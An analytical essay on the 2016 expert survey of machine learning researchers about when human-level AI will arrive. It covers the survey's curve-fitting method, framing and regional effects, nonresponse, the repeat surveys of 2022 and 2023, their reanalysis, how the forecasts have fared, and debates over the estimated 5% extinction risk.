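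To encourage less interested people to finish, the team promised $250 to every tenth person who completed the survey. With 352 respondents, that comes to about $8,750, nearly the same amount as FHI's first grant to AI Impacts.

### The authors and their ties to FHI

At the end of the questionnaire, Grace and Salvatier gave their affiliation as MIRI. The other two researchers named there were Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Baobao Zhang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper came out the next year with a fifth author, Owain Evans of FHI. It listed Grace under both FHI and AI Impacts, Salvatier under AI Impacts, Dafoe under both FHI and Yale, and Zhang under Yale.

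Three of the five authors therefore had a position at FHI. FHI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy helped fund the work. The paper thanks Bostrom "for inspiring this work" but does not explain whether he suggested the survey or whether the thanks refer to his earlier poll. FHI's link to this survey is better documented than its link to any of AI Impacts' earlier studies. Although AI Impacts was still based at MIRI, the paper mentions MIRI only in its references, as the publisher of Grace's 2013 report.

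### From three answers to one forecast

Each respondent gave three points on a curve. To combine them, Grace and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a standard probability curve that starts at zero, rises towards 100% and can have a long tail of late dates. Two numbers fix its shape and its spread over time. A computer chose the pair that made the squared distances between the curve and the three answers as small as possible.
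2. They averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability of HLMI within t years, and so on for N people, the combined probability is (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N.
3. They read the forecast off the combined curve. The 50% date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

Suppose three people give HLMI a 90%, 50% and 1% chance of arriving within 40 years. The average is 47%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% a little after 40 years, even though the middle person's forecast reaches 50% at exactly 40 years.

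Averaging probabilities limits the influence of extreme answers. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, a few very distant years pulled the mean 50% date to 2081, while the median was 2040. In the 2016 method, a person who expects HLMI in five hundred years and a person who expects it in five thousand both contribute a probability near zero for this century.

Fitting a gamma curve adds assumptions, especially for people who were asked about fixed years. Someone who gives chances of 5%, 10% and 20% for 10, 20 and 40 years has not said when the chance will reach 50%. The best-fitting gamma curve puts it at about 120 years, but that figure depends on the shape of the curve as much as on the person's answers. Every gamma curve also approaches 100%, so the method cannot represent a belief that HLMI may never exist. Müller and Bostrom had offered a "never" box, and 28 of their respondents ticked it for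 the 90% date. The printed version of the 2016 questionnaire has no such box.

The published forecast also averages over the two framings. This is a fair compromise when nobody knows which framing is better, but the resulting date depends partly on how many people received each version. The researchers calculated margins of error by repeatedly resampling the respondents. These margins show how much the forecast might change with a different set of similar people, but they do not cover errors from the wording or from the people who never replied.

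### The people who did not reply

Nearly four in five of the researchers contacted did not take part. To find out whether they differed from those who did, the team looked up a random sample of 399 non-respondents on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. They compared this sample with 406 respondents, 54 more than the 352 counted in the response rate. The paper does not explain the difference, but it may come from people who started the survey and did not finish it.

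| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |

Junior and less-cited researchers were overrepresented among the survey's respondents. Non-respondents had on average 65% more citations and two and a half more years in the field, and the share of women among them was almost twice as high. By the paper's tests, chance would produce a gap in seniority this large less than once in ten thousand times. Grace and colleagues call the differences in citations, seniority, gender and region small, but that is fair only for region, where gaps of this size could easily arise by chance.

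This would distort the forecasts if senior researchers expected different dates, but within the sample neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's answer. The paper's narrower claim, that a large bias from the measured characteristics can be ruled out, is therefore reasonable for HLMI dates.

A more worrying possibility is that people who think HLMI impossible or not worth discussing may have been less willing to answer. Dreyfus, for example, refused Müller and Bostrom's invitation to take part in their survey and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three of them answered. Those three did not expect HLMI clearly later than the other respondents did, but three people are too few to settle the matter. Grace's team compared many more people, but could not compare their opinions, because LinkedIn and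 Google Scholar do not record when a researcher expects human-level AI.

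## What the 2016 survey found and how its forecasts have fared

The 2016 respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. It gave full automation of labor a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. Grace and colleagues regarded the two questions as logically similar. The respondents' 50% date for HLMI was 77 years earlier than their 50% date for full automation of labor, even though HLMI cannot logically come first.

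### How much the wording mattered

Each person received only one of the two questions, so this gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. But the researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The table shows the medians of the raw answers, before curve fitting, from AI Impacts' results page. In each row, the first figure comes from people given the fixed-probabilities framing, and the others come from people given the fixed-years framing.

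| | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Full automation of labor | 90 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and full automation a 0.01% chance. Framing also changed the answers about HLMI alone. Respondents asked for a year said HLMI would reach a 50% chance in 40 years, while those asked for a probability gave it a 30% chance within 40 years.

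The two framings produced the closest answers about the near future. Both groups gave truck driving a 50% chance of being automated within 10 years. For AI researchers' work, one group expected a 50% chance of automation in 50 years, while the other gave only a 10% chance over the same period. AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently" gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities, but its figures for the 32 narrower tasks are more mixed. For 15 of those tasks, the median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of automation was exactly 10 years. When other respondents estimated the chance that the same tasks would be automated within 10 years, the median was below 50% for seven, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three.

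Nobody has established why respondents expected full automation so much later than HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers two repeats of the survey, suggests that people may not see jobs and tasks as closely connected. It also points out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that only the group asked about full automation had to think about particular jobs first.

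A remark in Slate Star Codex (2017) fits this last explanation. Respondents expected AI research to be automated in about 80 years, later than any of the other three jobs they were asked about. Slate Star Codex wondered whether this was because they knew that job in detail but pictured writing a bestseller only vaguely. If so, picturing real jobs makes people notice more obstacles, and the later dates might be more careful. But noticing more obstacles can also mislead people, since they may overlook ways around them.

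### Where the respondents had studied

Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. In a regression that also controlled for gender, seniority, citations and framing, a North American degree was associated with a predicted wait almost three times as long as an Asian one. The fixed-probabilities framing shortened the predicted wait by about 30%, a smaller effect than that of place of study.

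The table gives the number of years to a 50% chance for each job. It uses the later version of the paper because three job titles seem to be in the wrong rows in the first version.

| | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

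The Asian and North American groups gave nearly the same forecasts for truck drivers but differed by 64 years on full automation. The Asian group also put full automation about five years before the automation of AI research, which is impossible because full automation includes AI research. The five-year gap is small enough that it could come from fitting curves to a limited number of answers.

Grace and colleagues did not explain the regional gap, but it means that the headline date depends on who replies. A sample with more graduates of Chinese universities would have given an earlier date. The kind of expert surveyed seems to matter much less. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked an almost identical question. His median dates were 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for AI experts, close to the 2057 they report for the machine learning researchers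 in their own survey.

### What respondents expected from HLMI

The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within thirty years. The median estimates for a dramatic worldwide speed-up in technological progress, such as a tenfold one, were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Most respondents therefore did not expect an intelligence explosion, but did not dismiss it either. Of those who read a short version of the argument for one, 29% called it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

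For the long-run effect on humanity, the median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, "e.g. human extinction". The medians add up to only 80% because each comes from a separate set of answers. Grace found it especially notable that scientists would assign such a risk to a project they knew well, but added that the 5% could easily result from misusing small probabilities.

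Respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals could do great harm. About 70% thought the problem he described was at least moderately important, but 63% thought it was less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field. In a separate question, 48% wanted society to prioritize research on reducing AI's risks more than it did.

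The survey asked how much cheaper hardware had contributed to AI progress, which AI Impacts could not learn from price data. The median respondent estimated that AI would have progressed 50% less over the previous decade if computing had become 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times. Halving the progress in algorithms had the same estimated effect. The median estimates were 40% less progress with half the funding or half the work on training data, and 30% less with half the researchers' effort. Between 59 and 71 people answered each part.

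Hardware and algorithms thus came out as equally important, which matches the top of the range in Grace's 2013 report, where software had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. The two answers make more sense if better algorithms and faster computers are each of little use without the other. If their contributions were separate and added up to all progress, halving both would remove half of that progress, and the answers would sum to 50% rather than 100%.

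### Whether inconsistent answers are worth anything

A critic can argue that these results are worthless as dates. If a harmless change of wording moves the answer by 77 years, perhaps the respondents had no settled belief to measure, and the published year only reflects which wording the researchers chose. Slate Star Codex, whose author disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, came close to this view. He wrote that the framing effect made it hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion at all, and that their answers contradicted each other "and quite often themselves". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues accept much of the criticism, writing that such large effects suggest that even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

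The usual reply is to average over the framings. If one wording pushes dates too early and another too late, averaging them should remove part of the error, just as averaging many people's guesses does. Adamczewski (2024) adds, in his reanalysis of the 2023 survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, that combining things that differ somewhat is normal in science. He also points out that the original researchers already did this when they merged answers to the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions.

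This reply is only partly convincing. The truth may not lie between the answers to the two wordings, since both wordings could push answers in the same direction, and two is a very small number to average. Neither group gave the average of 45 and 122 years as its answer. But some of the survey's information doesn't depend on the average. For example, Slate Star Codex noted that several respondents were practically certain of human-level intelligence by 2035, which disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher expected it before 2050, whatever the correct date is.

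In Wiblin and Harris (2018), *How well can we actually predict the future?*, Grace said that asking machine learning researchers directly when high-level AI would appear was "probably pretty uninformative", and that nobody should take the answer as their main guess. She called it a small amount of evidence that might become more useful when combined with other methods. She did think that many more respondents would give near dates if such AI were very close. If so, a sharp shift toward earlier dates from one survey to the next should be more informative than the dates themselves.

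### Scoring the nearer forecasts

Grace had wanted predictions that someone could check within a few years. In March 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked the forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore 2023). The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year of trying, so he compared the tasks achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers because none of the fixed years had arrived.

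He judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of the tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. To find how many the respondents had expected, he estimated by eye the chance they had given each task and added up the chances:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% = 9.35

The total was about right. To judge the individual forecasts, Levermore calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability for each task and the result (1 if it happened and 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore first gave the respondents 0.19 and later corrected this to 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

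Levermore called this a fairly good job, but giving every task the same 31% chance, the share that actually happened, would also have scored about 0.21. Choosing 31% would have required hindsight, though, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down counted against the respondents. They also had some idea of which tasks would come first, since the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random. Overall, they judged the general pace well and the order moderately well.

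Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the survey's respondents expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. By December 2026, the errors in the predicted order are much larger. The first of the survey's fixed years, ten years after it was conducted, has also passed. The table compares five forecasts with what has happened. The truck driver forecast covers a whole job rather than a narrow task.

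| | Year of 50% chance | Median chance within 10 years | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable mathematical theorems | 2059 | 5% | Decades early |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 5% | Decades early |
| Folding laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 55% | Probably late |
| Truck driver | 2027 | 50% | Date not yet reached |
| Winning a 5 km street race on two legs | 2028 | 30% | Date not yet reached |

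The most serious errors were about mathematics. Respondents expected AI to need 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students that uses problems with known solutions, and 43 years to routinely choose and prove publishable theorems. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there a year later, and by late 2026 they were also proving research conjectures that had been open for decades. Choosing good theorems is a different skill, but the forecast was wrong by decades about proving them, which respondents presumably thought was the harder part.

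This error persisted in October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked similar questions again. The new respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

Laundry is harder to judge. The task was to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, so a slow demonstration does not qualify. The forecast date was early 2022, and Levermore's finding about robotics a year later suggests that no robot had met this standard by then. In 2023, respondents still expected this to happen within the following ten years. It is too soon to call the forecasts for truck driving and the street race over-optimistic. Driverless trucks must be both cheaper and better than human drivers, so a few working ones would not settle that forecast.

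These results do not show whether the HLMI date is too early or too late. HLMI covers every task, so it arrives only when machines can do the last one. Early success in mathematics removes what looked like one of the last obstacles, but slow progress in robotics could still delay HLMI. Levermore warned that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over several decades.

### Repeating the survey

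In 2019 Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the first survey, ran a follow-up with other researchers. They wrote to 2,652 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018, and 524 took part. The new survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. This is a lower standard than every task, so the forecast dates are not directly comparable with those from 2016. *2022 expert survey on progress in ai* warns that many other questions had changed too, which matters because answers are very sensitive to wording. Views on HLMI's effects were broadly similar to those in the first survey, with medians of 20% for an extremely good outcome and 2% for an extremely bad one.

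AI Impacts asked the original questions again in 2022 and 2023, with only small changes. The 2022 survey again went to authors at the two conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML, and 17% of those contacted responded. In 2023 the team added authors from three more conferences and a journal, and 15% responded.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
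|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for full automation in the first row comes from the 2025 paper and is two years earlier than the original 122 years would imply. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI barely changed, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Over the next 14 months or so, during which ChatGPT was released, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

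The wider sample does not seem to explain the change, because the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences, 58% of the total, gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The wording does not explain it either, because answers shifted in both framings of the question. Between 2016 and 2023, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 40 years to 20 in one framing, and the median chance of HLMI within 20 years rose from 10% to 30% in the other. For full automation, the time fell from 90 years to 70 and the chance within 20 years rose from 0.01% to 2%. Each of these figures is doubtful as a forecast, but together they are good evidence that researchers came to expect both milestones sooner.

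In 2023 the answers still depended on how the question was worded. The fitted curves reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and in 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The gap between HLMI and full automation was still about 70 years. Respondents with first degrees from Asia again expected HLMI much sooner than those with first degrees from North America. These effects have now appeared in three separate samples, so they are unlikely to be accidents of the first one.

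Forecasts for narrow tasks changed in a more puzzling way. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average shift was one year. But of the 18 tasks that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023. This may be partly because the researchers kept every old task on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. Respondents asked how many years a task will take may assume that it hasn't been done yet. In 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, they still gave future dates for AI writing a good high-school history essay.

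The repeat surveys also largely removed the conflict between Hanson's method and direct questions, at least for HLMI. His method extrapolates from how far a subfield has come toward human-level performance. The answers he gathered informally had implied a median date in the 24th century. In 2023 the same kind of calculation put human-level performance in the median respondent's own area only 19 years away, slightly sooner than the 24 years they gave for HLMI directly. The calculation ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% thought it had been faster in the first.

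Respondents' opinions about the consequences became somewhat less favourable. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The share who wanted safety research to have a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016, by the later paper's count, to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

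AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024 but had not published the results by April 2026. That month, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. It contrasted the survey's date of 2047 with forecasts from prediction markets and models of computing growth, which now centre on the 2030s. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The survey's 2047 is therefore probably out of date even as a measure of opinion, although the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still had a median of 2050 in 2026.

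### The reanalysis of December 2024

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data, and Ben Weinstein-Raun announced the reanalysis on AI Impacts' blog. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended it to anyone interested in how to collect and present experts' estimates, and released the code so that others could try different methods. Adamczewski objected most to how people used the two headline dates. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven reported at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for HLMI.

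He therefore treated the two questions as different wordings of one question and pooled the answers, giving each question equal weight. He also took the median of the individual curves instead of their mean.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

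The pooled date is 26 years later than the one most articles had quoted. Adamczewski recommended against reducing the survey to a single year, and suggested saying that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Even that range doesn't show how much they disagreed, since the middle half of the respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

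Using the median also makes the forecast look more certain than the mean does. The chance of full automation reaches 80% in 2103 with the median, but in 2843 with the original method. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement. He found that one large group of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near 0% and another put it near 100%, so a figure in the middle represents very few of them.

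His example of another averaging method shows why the choice is hard. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance and another gives 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, even though that expert now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds would instead fall from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This method is better if people mean their extreme answers, but worse if they are overconfident. It also can't be used on this survey without adjustment, because many respondents gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%.

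Adamczewski also tested the gamma curve that the original team had fitted to each person's three answers. The curve has only two parameters, so it often cannot pass through all three points, and more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. The original curves therefore misrepresent some individuals' answers but are not an important source of error in the headline dates.

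### Criticisms of the method

Much of the public argument about the 2023 survey was about extinction rather than dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described a series of headlines in early January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace answered critics on the AI Impacts blog in October 2025, arguing that most objections to the method came from misunderstandings.

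Some critics thought respondents had skipped the questions about extinction, because only about a quarter of them appeared to have answered one version. Grace explained that the survey had assigned three versions at random and nearly everyone had answered one. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end. She also calculated the worst case, in which everyone who left early or skipped the question was less worried than everyone who answered. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the answers given, which was still 5%.

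Others worried that the survey had attracted people who were already afraid of AI. Grace replied that the invitation did not mention risk, and that only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence was that respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. This makes it very unlikely that people already afraid of AI produced the result. It is weaker evidence about whether others refused to take part because they found the subject foolish. Grace had an informal poll of non-respondents on this, but only 12 had answered.

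The 15% response rate appears normal for a survey of this size. Grace compared it with an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only around 10%. A similarly large survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a rate of 4%. However, some groups replied less often than others, which could have biased the results. People with first degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk. A fully representative sample might therefore have given slightly earlier dates.

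Another objection is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller. In a study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace answered that someone who means 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She also noted that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. But she accepted that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind, since the questions also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

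She listed the inconsistency of the experts' predictions first among the survey's real weaknesses, and wrote that there was little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. She still had two reasons for asking the experts. First, the survey disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments have to decide now whether to hurry or restrain AI, and each decision depends on a guess about the future, even if nobody states it.

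Her first reason is strong because it holds even if the respondents are wrong, as long as they are worried. The second shows that governments need somebody's guesses, but not that AI researchers' guesses are the best available. In 2022, Karger and colleagues also asked different kinds of forecaster for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting nearer events.
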